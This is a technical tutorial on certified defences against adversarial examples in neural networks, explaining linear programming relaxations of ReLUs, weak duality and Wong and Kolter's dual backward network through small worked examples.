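# Linear programming relaxations as a provable defence against adversarial attacks on neural networks

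## Adversarial risk and why an upper bound on it is useful

Linear programming relaxation is a way of proving that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's decision, and of training networks for which such proofs succeed. The need for it arose when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to increase an image classifier's error, could make the classifier misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the definition has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes it as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one, for which the model gives the wrong output.

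Many of the defences that followed worked only until somebody designed a better attack. The defence described here computes an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change to the input could cause, and trains the network to lower that bound, so it does not depend on guessing the attack.

### A classifier and its margins

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, here pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and gives each class a score called a logit. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The network computes the logits from the input through layers of units. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values to get its pre-activation a, then outputs max(0, a). This function is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is on when a is positive and off otherwise.

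The margin of the true class over another class is the true class's logit minus the other's. The classifier is right exactly when all these margins are positive.

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes is enough to show most of what follows:

- pre-activations: a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂
- logit of class A: max(0, a₁)
- logit of class B: 3 · max(0, a₂) + 0.78

The image x = (0.5, 0.6) has true class A. The first unit is on, with a₁ = 1.1, and the second is off, with a₂ = −0.1. The logits are 1.1 and 0.78, so the margin is 0.32 and the network classifies the image correctly.

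### The perturbation set and the adversarial risk

A guarantee needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do. "Imperceptible" is hard to define, so researchers commonly use a stand-in. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes this practice, in which the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. The permitted inputs form the perturbation set, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original input x. A rotated photograph usually lies outside this set, so a proof about the set usually does not cover it. The attacker is also assumed to know the network's weights, which is called the white-box setting.

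Even a very small ε can change a network's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports changing the output of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow et al. attribute this to tiny changes adding up across many inputs. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the pre-activation by εmn. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 0.7, although no pixel has visibly changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets a pixel of brightness 120 (on the scale from 0 to 255) move between 112 and 128. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are nearly black and white, researchers often allow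 0.1 or 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that is large when the network favours wrong classes. The adversarial risk is the average loss when the worst member of its perturbation set replaces each input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the training objective. For n training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ and network weights θ, the task is

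$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the loss (the inner maximum), while the defender looks for weights that keep even this worst-case loss small (the outer minimum).

In the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1, the perturbation set is a square, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. The lowest margin in the square is only 0.02, at the corner (0.6, 0.5), where the second unit has switched on. This margin is still positive, so no permitted attack changes the classification. At ε = 0.11, the corresponding corner, (0.61, 0.49), has a margin of −0.04, so it is an adversarial example.

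### Why the inner maximum is hard

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the linear classifier, for which the attacker's problem has an exact solution. The attacker moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight in the margin, lowering the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two-pixel network is also linear near the example image, where only the first unit is on and both weights are 1. At ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a worst margin of 0.32 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.12, at the corner (0.4, 0.5).

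The true worst margin is 0.02, at a different corner. The formula fails because the second unit, which is inactive at the original image, switches on wherever x₁ exceeds x₂, and the margin then falls three times as fast as a₂ grows. ReLUs divide the perturbation set into pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, with slopes that differ between pieces. The loss is therefore not concave in the input and can have several separate peaks. Climbing one of them gives no indication of whether there is a higher one elsewhere.

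An exact method could treat every combination of on and off units as a separate case, each of which is easy, but with n units there may be 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver does much better than plain enumeration. It starts by solving the linear part without the ReLU conditions. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the bounds the solver derives along the way often show that a unit can only be on, or only off, so the solver doesn't have to consider both cases.

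Katz and colleagues used this solver to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so plain enumeration would have meant checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even so, finding the smallest damaging perturbation of one input to a network of that size takes several hours, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Later exact verifiers, which use branch and bound, can handle larger networks, but training would require running the verifier on every example in every pass through the data.

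### Attacks bound the risk from below

The usual way out is to search for a bad perturbation without insisting on the worst. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step: it computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size η and, after each, moves the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation set, an operation written Π:

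$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example, replaces the original input with the perturbed one, and updates the weights as usual. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on clean digits but 6.4% under the one-step attack at ε = 0.3. After adversarial training with PGD, accuracy stayed above 89% against their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, the corresponding accuracy was 45.8%.

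An attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, because the input it finds belongs to the perturbation set and so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the true risk and the measured one the model's obscurity to that attack. A model can score well because few adversarial examples exist or because the attack is bad at finding them, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

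The two-pixel network has this defect. When PGD starts at the image with ε = 0.11, the second unit is off, so the gradient does not depend on it. PGD lowers both pixels and stops at (0.39, 0.49), where the margin is 0.10. The image passes this test despite the adversarial example at (0.61, 0.49). With small steps, PGD finds that example only if the second unit is already on at the starting point, which is true of about one random start in seven. A few restarts are an easy fix for two pixels, but with thousands of pixels no fixed number of restarts guarantees that PGD will find an adversarial example if one exists. The measured accuracy therefore depends on how much computation the attack uses. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, it was 93.2% after one PGD run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

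Between 2017 and 2018, this weakness undid a series of published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, which left PGD without a usable search direction. Where a defence first cleaned the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, the attack ran that operation normally in the forward direction but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. This and related techniques defeated six of the defences completely and one partly.

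Uesato and colleagues reached similar results without gradients, by estimating the direction of increase from random trial steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which purifies images before classification, from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10. It also reduced the accuracy of a denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 75% to zero. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) used only existing techniques to reduce both that denoiser and a second defence from the same conference to 0% accuracy at ε = 4/255.

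Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially with PGD, and neither Athalye and colleagues nor Uesato and colleagues could push its accuracy much below the claimed figure. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but as they acknowledge, it does not exclude isolated points of much higher loss. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender must show that no attack can work, because an attacker needs only one that does.

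### What changes with an upper bound

Suppose instead that a procedure returns a number which the worst-case loss cannot exceed. For each example,

loss found by an attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ upper bound.

If the right-hand number is small, the middle one is small too, whatever attacks people later invent within the same perturbation set. The same holds for averages over examples, and so for the adversarial risk. Raghunathan and colleagues were among the first to apply this to neural networks, using a different relaxation from the linear one. In 2018 they trained a network with one hidden layer that misclassified 4.2% of clean MNIST test digits, and proved that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise its error on those digits above 35%. This guarantee is weak, and the true worst-case error may be far below 35%.

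The second advantage is that gradient descent can reduce the upper bound like any other loss, if the bound is differentiable in the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this is also safer than reducing a lower bound. The lower bound is far too small wherever an attack performs badly, so minimising it can lead to networks that defeat the attack without being robust. Minimising an upper bound tends to avoid weights for which the bound is loose, because it overstates their risk. Training may therefore also avoid some robust networks whose robustness the bound is too loose to prove.

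### Linear programs, relaxation and weak duality

The upper bounds come from linear programs. A linear program is the problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of variables, subject to linear equations or inequalities. For example, we might minimise 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≥ 4, x + 2y ≥ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The minimum is 10, at x = y = 2. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently even with many variables.

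Relaxation turns a hard problem into one of this kind by allowing more solutions. Suppose three corridors connect three rooms, one for each pair, and every corridor needs a guard in at least one of its two end rooms. The minimum is two guards. If guards no longer have to come in whole numbers, half a guard in each room meets the requirement for every corridor, and the minimum falls to 1.5. No real arrangement can use 1.5 guards, but every real arrangement is still allowed in the relaxed problem, so the relaxed minimum can never be higher than the real one. A relaxed minimum of 1.5 therefore proves that one guard is not enough.

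Weak duality gives a guaranteed bound without solving the linear program. In the first example, doubling the first condition gives 2x + 2y ≥ 8. Because y is not negative, 2x + 3y is at least as large as 2x + 2y, so the minimum is at least 8. Multiplying the second condition by 1.5 gives 1.5x + 3y ≥ 9, and hence a bound of 9. Adding the two original conditions gives 2x + 3y ≥ 10, which is the exact answer. Weak duality is the fact that any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Finding the multipliers that give the highest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual.

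For a classifier, the adversary tries to minimise the margin over the perturbation set. A lower bound on every margin gives an upper bound on the usual classification loss, which grows as margins shrink. Everything in this minimisation problem is linear except the ReLUs. Each pixel lies between two numbers, each pre-activation is a weighted sum, and the margin is a difference of two logits. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) replaced each ReLU with linear inequalities.

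## Writing the attacker's best case as a linear program

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what this replacement does. It keeps the hidden layer of the two-pixel network, with pre-activations a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. The outputs of its two ReLUs are z₁ = max(0, a₁) and z₂ = max(0, a₂). The output layer is new, and scores a true class and two wrong classes, A and B:

- logit of the true class: 3.5 − z₂
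- logit of class A: z₁
- logit of class B: 1 − z₁

Subtraction gives the two margins, at least one of which the attacker has to push below zero:

- margin over A: 3.5 − z₁ − z₂
- margin over B: 2.5 + z₁ − z₂

The original input is (0, 0). Brightness is now measured relative to mid-grey, so it can be negative. Both units output 0 at this input, and the margins are 3.5 and 2.5. With ε = 1, the perturbation set is the square in which x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

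### The adversarial polytope

Wong and Kolter use the name adversarial polytope for the set of all logit vectors that the network can produce from the perturbation set. If f_θ(x) stands for the logits at input x, this set is

$$\mathcal{Z}_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, f_\theta(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Each margin is linear in the logits, so the attacker minimises a linear function over this set, which is difficult only because of the set's shape.

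For the small network, we can work out the shape directly. The logits depend on the input only through z₁ and z₂, so we only need to know which pairs (z₁, z₂) can occur. When both units are on, z₁ + z₂ = a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is on, its output is at most 2 and the other's is 0. The reachable pairs therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The margin over A reaches its minimum of 1.5 where z₁ + z₂ = 2, for example at the input (1, 0). The margin over B reaches its minimum of 0.5 where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, at the input (1, −1). Both minimums are positive, so no permitted attack changes the classification.

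This reachable set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but most reachable sets are not. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) includes a simple nonconvex example in a proof. One input x between −1 and 1 feeds two ReLUs, with pre-activations x + 1 and x. As x rises, the pair of outputs moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The set is not convex because the outputs never reach (1, 0.5), the point halfway between the two ends.

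A linear program cannot describe such a bent path, because the points that satisfy its constraints always form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. Wong and Kolter therefore enclose the adversarial polytope in a larger convex set, which they build one ReLU at a time, and minimise the margin over that set.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Suppose that a unit's pre-activation a stays between two known numbers, ℓ and u, for every input in the perturbation set, and that ℓ is negative and u positive. The unit is then unstable, since the attacker may be able to switch it on or off. Plotted against a, its output z runs along the horizontal axis from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and its three sides are linear inequalities:

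$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{u\,(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The first two inequalities hold for a real ReLU because max(0, a) is never smaller than 0 or a. The third keeps the output on or below the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − ℓ). This line meets the ReLU's graph at both ends and lies above it in between. The bounds ℓ and u must be fixed before the program is solved. If they were variables, the third inequality would contain products of variables and no longer be linear.

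The triangle allows outputs that no ReLU would produce. The excess is greatest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −uℓ/(u − ℓ). With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, that is 1. With ℓ = −0.1 and u = 2, it is less than 0.1, so the triangle adds little error for a unit that the attacker can barely switch off. Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle is the best possible convex relaxation of a single ReLU, but a convex set for several units together can be smaller than the one their separate triangles define.

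One linear equation describes a stable unit exactly, so it needs no triangle. If u ≤ 0, the unit is off throughout the perturbation set and z = 0. If ℓ ≥ 0, it is on throughout and z = a.

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced these inequalities for an exact solver. The solver searched through combinations of on and off units, using the linear approximation of the whole network to help with the search. Wong and Kolter dropped the search and kept the approximation, giving up exact answers for a calculation fast enough to repeat during training.

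Exact verifiers still use such inequalities. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, describe the same division into units that are always off, always on or undecided. For the undecided ones, they replace the triangle's two lower sides with a single bound z ≥ αa, where α is any number from 0 to 1. This bound is valid because adding α times z ≥ a to (1 − α) times z ≥ 0 gives z ≥ αa. One bound is easier to pass from layer to layer than two, but it admits more false outputs.

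### Bounds for the first layer

For the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives ℓ and u directly. As with a linear classifier, the extremes come from moving every input by ε with or against the sign of its weight. For a unit with weights w and constant b,

$$\ell = w^\top x + b - \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|, \qquad u = w^\top x + b + \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|.$$

In the small network, both pre-activations are 0 at the original input, and each unit's absolute weights sum to 2. With ε = 1, each pre-activation therefore lies in [−2, 2]. These bounds are tight, since a₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1) and a₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1). Both units are unstable, and the upper side of each triangle is z ≤ 1 + a/2.

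In deeper layers, the inputs to a unit are the outputs of ReLUs, so finding good values of ℓ and u means bounding a smaller version of the same problem for each unit. Any valid bounds give a valid relaxation, but loose bounds make the triangles larger. Wong and Kolter warn that larger triangles give the adversary too much freedom to create activations that no actual input produces.

### The full program

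It remains to join the pieces. Let z₁ now stand for the whole perturbed input, aᵢ and zᵢ for the lists of pre-activations and outputs in layer i, and a_k for the logits. The matrix Wᵢ and the vector bᵢ hold the weights and constants that lead from layer i to the next. The vector c has a 1 in the true class's position, a −1 in the position of one wrong class and zeros elsewhere, so that cᵀa_k is the margin. The linear program is

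$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & c^\top a_k \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_j-\varepsilon \le z_{1,j} \le x_j+\varepsilon && \text{for each input } j,\\
& W_i z_i + b_i = a_{i+1} && \text{for each layer } i < k,\\
& z_{i,j} = 0 && \text{for units that are always off},\\
& z_{i,j} = a_{i,j} && \text{for units that are always on},\\
& z_{i,j}\ge 0,\quad z_{i,j}\ge a_{i,j}, \\
& (u_{i,j}-\ell_{i,j})\,z_{i,j} \le u_{i,j}\,(a_{i,j}-\ell_{i,j}) && \text{for unstable units}.
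\end{aligned}
$$

The first line of conditions defines the perturbation set, and the second defines the network's arithmetic, which the program represents exactly. Only the conditions for unstable units are approximate. Each unstable unit adds three inequalities, whereas it would double the number of cases in an exact enumeration.

For the margin over A in the small network, with z₁ and z₂ again the two hidden outputs, the program is to minimise 3.5 − z₁ − z₂ subject to

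- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z₁ ≥ 0, z₁ ≥ a₁ and z₁ ≤ 1 + a₁/2
- z₂ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ a₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 + a₂/2

Adding the two upper inequalities gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 + (a₁ + a₂)/2. Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, the right-hand side is 2 + x₁, which is at most 3, so the margin over A is at least 0.5. The program reaches this value at the input (1, 0), where both pre-activations are 1 and both relaxed outputs are 1.5. Real ReLUs would output 1 each, for a margin of 1.5.

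The margin over B is 2.5 + z₁ − z₂. The program's constraints keep z₁ at or above 0 and z₂ at or below 2, so this margin is at least 0.5. The minimum occurs at the input (1, −1), where z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2. The real network produces the same values at that input, so the relaxation's bound on this margin is exact.

### Why each wrong class needs its own program

The attacker succeeds by pushing any one margin below zero, so the defender must bound the smallest margin over all wrong classes. The smallest of several linear functions is not itself linear, so the defender minimises each margin with a separate linear program and takes the lowest result. The programs have the same constraints and differ only in c. For the ten digits of MNIST, each image needs nine programs.

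Each margin has to be minimised in its own program, because different margins can reach their minimums at different points in the relaxation. At the input (1, −1), for instance, a₁ = 0 and the triangle allows any z₁ from 0 to 1. The margin over A is lowest when z₁ = 1, and the margin over B when z₁ = 0. Solving only for the lowest margin over A gives the point (z₁, z₂) = (1, 2), where the margin over B is 1.5, although the minimum margin over B is 0.5.

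### What a positive or negative minimum proves

Let p be the true minimum of a margin over the perturbation set and q the minimum that the linear program finds. Take any permitted input and run the real network on it. The pre-activations and outputs that result satisfy every condition of the program: the input is within ε of the original, the weighted sums are correct, and each ReLU's output lies on its graph and therefore inside its triangle. Every real run of the network is thus also a solution of the program, with the same margin. As with the guards in the corridors, allowing extra solutions cannot raise the minimum:

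$$q \le p.$$

If q is positive, so is p. If this holds for every wrong class, the true class has the highest logit throughout the perturbation set, and the programs have certified the input. In the small network, both minima are 0.5, so the input (0, 0) is certified at ε = 1.

A negative q doesn't show whether an attack exists, because p can still be positive or negative. Suppose the constant in the margin over A is 2.5 instead of 3.5, with everything else unchanged. The true minimum falls to 0.5 and the program's to −0.5, so the network is still robust at this input, but the program cannot certify it. If the constant is 1.5, the true minimum is −0.5, so an attack exists, and the program's minimum is −1.5, which is negative as before.

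The program's solution includes an input, and running the real network on it takes little compute and shows whether it is an adversarial example. With the constant at 2.5, the program may return (1, 0), where the true margin is 0.5, so this input is not an adversarial example, but another might be. With the constant at 1.5, the true margin at (1, 0) is −0.5, so the check finds an attack.

Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, states the general rule that a relaxed verifier never certifies a non-robust input, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

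### Where the program loses precision

The gap between 1.5 and 0.5 for the margin over A arises because the program relaxes each ReLU separately. Its solution gives both units a pre-activation of 1 and an output of 1.5. On the first unit's triangle, that point lies three quarters of the way along the upper side from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so it is a weighted average of two real states of the unit, one from the input (−1, −1) and one from (1, 1). The second unit's point is a similar average of its states at the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The program does not require the two averages to use the same inputs.

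Mao and colleagues give an even simpler example, a network that computes ReLU(x) and subtracts an identical copy of it. The output is always 0, but when x ranges from −1 to 1, the linear program gives each copy its own triangle, which at x = 0 allows any value from 0 to 0.5. The program can therefore set one copy to 0.5 and the other to 0, so the tightest output bounds it can give are −0.5 and 0.5.

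Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) give a worked example with the same hidden layer and input range as the small network in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. They ask whether z₁ + 2z₂ can exceed 4. It cannot, but the triangles allow a value of 5, so the proof fails. Adding an inequality that links the two units would fix it.

Loose values of ℓ and u weaken the bound further. If we knew only that a₁ and a₂ lie in [−3, 3], the upper sides would become z ≤ 1.5 + a/2, and the program's minimum for the margin over A would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. We could then no longer certify the network, even though neither it nor the attacker had changed.

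When no unit is unstable, the program is exact. Adding 2 to both hidden pre-activations moves their ranges to [0, 4], so both units are always on and z = a. The margin over A becomes −0.5 − 2x₁, with a minimum of −2.5, and the margin over B becomes 2.5 + 2x₂, with a minimum of 0.5. The program finds both minima. Its negative result for A is now correct, because this network is not robust and misclassifies even the original input. If we also raise the constant in the margin over A by 4, to make up for the larger hidden outputs, the true minimum and the program's are both 1.5.

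The size of the perturbation set also matters. In the original small network, the true minimum of the margin over A is 3.5 − 2ε, while the program gives 3.5 − 3ε. For the margin over B, both are 2.5 − 2ε. The network therefore withstands every attack with ε below 1.25, but the program certifies it only for ε below about 1.17.

Wong and Kolter saw the same effect in networks with random weights, two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. Because there were only two inputs, they could cover the perturbation set densely and plot the true adversarial polytope inside the convex outer set, at ε = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The two sets nearly coincided at small ε, but the outer set became much larger than the true polytope as ε grew. A larger ε makes more units unstable and widens the triangles of units that were already unstable. Wong and Kolter warn against reading too much into random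 networks, since in practice what matters is how loose the bound is on networks trained to make it small.

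## Bounding the linear program with one backward pass

Checking one image takes one linear program for each wrong class, which a standard solver can manage, but training takes far too many programs to solve this way. Salman and colleagues, who solved such programs exactly to verify trained networks, reported an average of about ten seconds per program, with longer times for wider or deeper networks. They also solved roughly one program per hidden unit for each image to get the best values of ℓ and u. At that rate, a network with 10,000 units needs about 100,000 programs for ten MNIST images, or eleven days of computing, so they used a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

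MNIST has 60,000 training images with nine wrong classes each, so one pass through the data requires solving 540,000 linear programs, even if ℓ and u were already known. At ten seconds per program, one pass would take about two months. Wong and Kolter trained their MNIST network for 100 passes, which would take 17 years at that rate. Earlier solutions help little because every update changes the weights and therefore the programs.

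Wong and Kolter replace the solver with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, which gives a lower bound on the program's minimum once ℓ and u are known. A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how the loss depends on each weight.

### Why any dual solution is enough

By weak duality, any permitted choice of multipliers for the program's constraints gives a number J that is at most the program's minimum q. With p again standing for the true worst margin,

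$$J \le q \le p.$$

J is a valid bound for any choice of multipliers, though a poor choice makes it smaller and may prevent certification. Salman and colleagues point out that a search over multipliers can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. By contrast, if a solver searching for the lowest margin in the original program stops early, the margin it has found is at or above q, so it cannot be used as a lower bound.

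The best multipliers reach q exactly, so working with multipliers loses nothing in principle. Salman and colleagues proved that q is also the best bound obtainable by applying multipliers directly to the real ReLUs instead of their triangles.

### The multipliers

As before, z₁ is the perturbed input, aᵢ and zᵢ are the pre-activations and outputs of layer i, and a_k holds the logits. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which can have either sign for an equation but must be nonnegative for an inequality.

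- the network's arithmetic, aᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ: a vector νᵢ₊₁
- the lower side z ≥ 0 of an unstable unit's triangle: μ
- the lower side z ≥ a: τ
- the upper side (u − ℓ)z ≤ u(a − ℓ): λ

Now add to the margin the amount by which each constraint fails, times its multiplier:

$$
\begin{aligned}
c^\top a_k &+ \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top\,(a_{i+1}-W_iz_i-b_i)\\
&+ \sum_{\text{unstable}}\Big(-\mu z+\tau\,(a-z)+\lambda\big((u-\ell)z-ua+u\ell\big)\Big).
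\end{aligned}
$$

At any point that satisfies the constraints, the terms with ν are zero and the other added terms are zero or negative, so the sum is at most the margin. The minimum of the sum is therefore a lower bound on the minimum margin. This holds even if we drop every constraint except the limits on the input and let all the a's and z's vary freely.

With free variables, the minimum is minus infinity unless each variable's total coefficient is zero. This requirement determines most of the multipliers. The coefficient of the logits is c + ν_k, so ν_k = −c. For the other layers, define ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁, which carries the multipliers of one layer back through the weights to the layer before. For an unstable unit, setting the coefficients of a and z to zero gives

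$$\nu = u\lambda-\tau, \qquad \hat\nu=(u-\ell)\lambda-\mu-\tau .$$

For a stable unit, the same reasoning gives ν = ν̂ if it is always on and ν = 0 if it is always off.

### Why the upper and lower sides take turns

Each unstable unit still has three multipliers and only two equations, but a general fact about linear programs narrows the choice. At the best solution, a multiplier can be positive only if its inequality holds with equality. The triangle's upper side meets its lower sides only at the corners (ℓ, 0) and (u, u), so at any other point either λ is zero or μ and τ both are.

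Write [v]₊ for max(v, 0) and [v]₋ for max(−v, 0). Both are non-negative, and v = [v]₊ − [v]₋. The second equation above now splits by sign:

$$(u-\ell)\lambda=[\hat\nu]_+, \qquad \mu+\tau=[\hat\nu]_- .$$

If ν̂ is positive, the bound uses the upper side of the triangle. If it is negative, the bound uses the lower sides, and only the split between them remains open. Let α, a number from 0 to 1, be the share that goes to z ≥ a, so that τ = α[ν̂]₋. Substituting into ν = uλ − τ gives

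$$\nu=\frac{u}{u-\ell}\,[\hat\nu]_+-\alpha\,[\hat\nu]_- .$$

The two corners need a separate argument because both kinds of constraint can be tight there. In Salman and colleagues' version of the dual, equal weights on the upper and lower constraints contribute a term equal to minus that weight times the distance between the two sides. This term is never positive, so cancelling the common part of the upper and lower multipliers never lowers the bound. This step only concerns how good the bound can be. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, because the resulting multipliers are non-negative and satisfy the equations.

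### The backward network

Together, these rules make up Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1. Start with ν_k = −c and repeat two steps from the last layer to the first:

$$
\hat\nu_i=W_i^\top\nu_{i+1},\qquad
\nu_{i,j}=
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{unit always off}\\
\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{unit always on}\\
\dfrac{u}{u-\ell}\;\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{unit unstable, positive value}\\
\alpha\,\hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{unit unstable, negative value.}
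\end{cases}
$$

The dual network is almost the same as ordinary backpropagation, which multiplies by the transposed weights, then by 1 for each unit that is on and by 0 for each that is off. It differs only at unstable units, where it multiplies positive values by u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the triangle's upper side. With ℓ = −2 and u = 2, that factor is 1/2.

What remains of the long sum, after all the a's and z's have dropped out, is the bound itself:

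$$
J=-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i\;-\;x^\top\hat\nu_1\;-\;\varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1\;+\sum_{\text{unstable}}\ell_{i,j}\,[\nu_{i,j}]_+ .
$$

The first two terms are the margin the original image would have if each unstable ReLU were a straight line through the origin with the slope used in the backward pass. The third term is the attacker's contribution and has the same form as for a linear classifier, where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ν̂₁. The last term is zero or negative because ℓ is negative. It accounts for the height of the triangle's upper side, which passes above the origin. Only units with positive ν̂ contribute to it, because the others depend on the lower sides, which pass through the origin.

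### Two margins by hand

The three-class network has inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, each with range [−2, 2]. If z₁ and z₂ are the hidden outputs, the margin is 3.5 − z₁ − z₂ over A and 2.5 + z₁ − z₂ over B. At the hidden layer, ν̂ lists the margin's coefficients of z₁ and z₂ with their signs reversed, so it is (1, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B.

For A, both values are positive. The backward pass halves them to 0.5 and 0.5, then multiplies by the first layer's weights. The first input gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The original input is zero, so the image term vanishes. The constants contribute 3.5, the attacker takes away 1, and each unstable unit takes away 2 × 0.5 = 1:

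$$J=3.5-1-2=0.5.$$

This equals the minimum of the linear program. The earlier solution by hand added the two upper inequalities, and the backward pass computes the same combination automatically.

For B, the first unit's ν̂ is negative, so α matters.

| | A | B, α = 0.5 | B, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν̂ at the hidden units | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| ν at the hidden units | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |
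| ν̂ at the inputs | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −1.5) |
| Constants | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacker's term | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Unstable units | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both bounds on the margin over B are valid, since the true minimum is 0.5, but only the first proves that the margin is positive. J for this margin is 1 − α − |0.5 − α|, which stays at 0.5 for every α up to 0.5 and then falls linearly to −0.5 at α = 1.

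### Fixing the slope

Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − ℓ) for every unstable unit instead of searching for the best value. Positive and negative values of ν̂ then get the same factor, which makes the backward pass linear. Each layer's step becomes multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with entries 0 for units that are always off, 1 for units that are always on, and u/(u − ℓ) for unstable units. Reversing the sign of c reverses the sign of every ν, so one pass gives both a lower and an upper bound on the same quantity.

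They also offer a theoretical reason for this value. Using a second derivation of the dual, they describe u/(u − ℓ) as the largest α that does not loosen the bound. The margin over B fits that description, since its turning point is at exactly 0.5. The description does not hold in general, because the best slope for one unit depends on the rest of the network.

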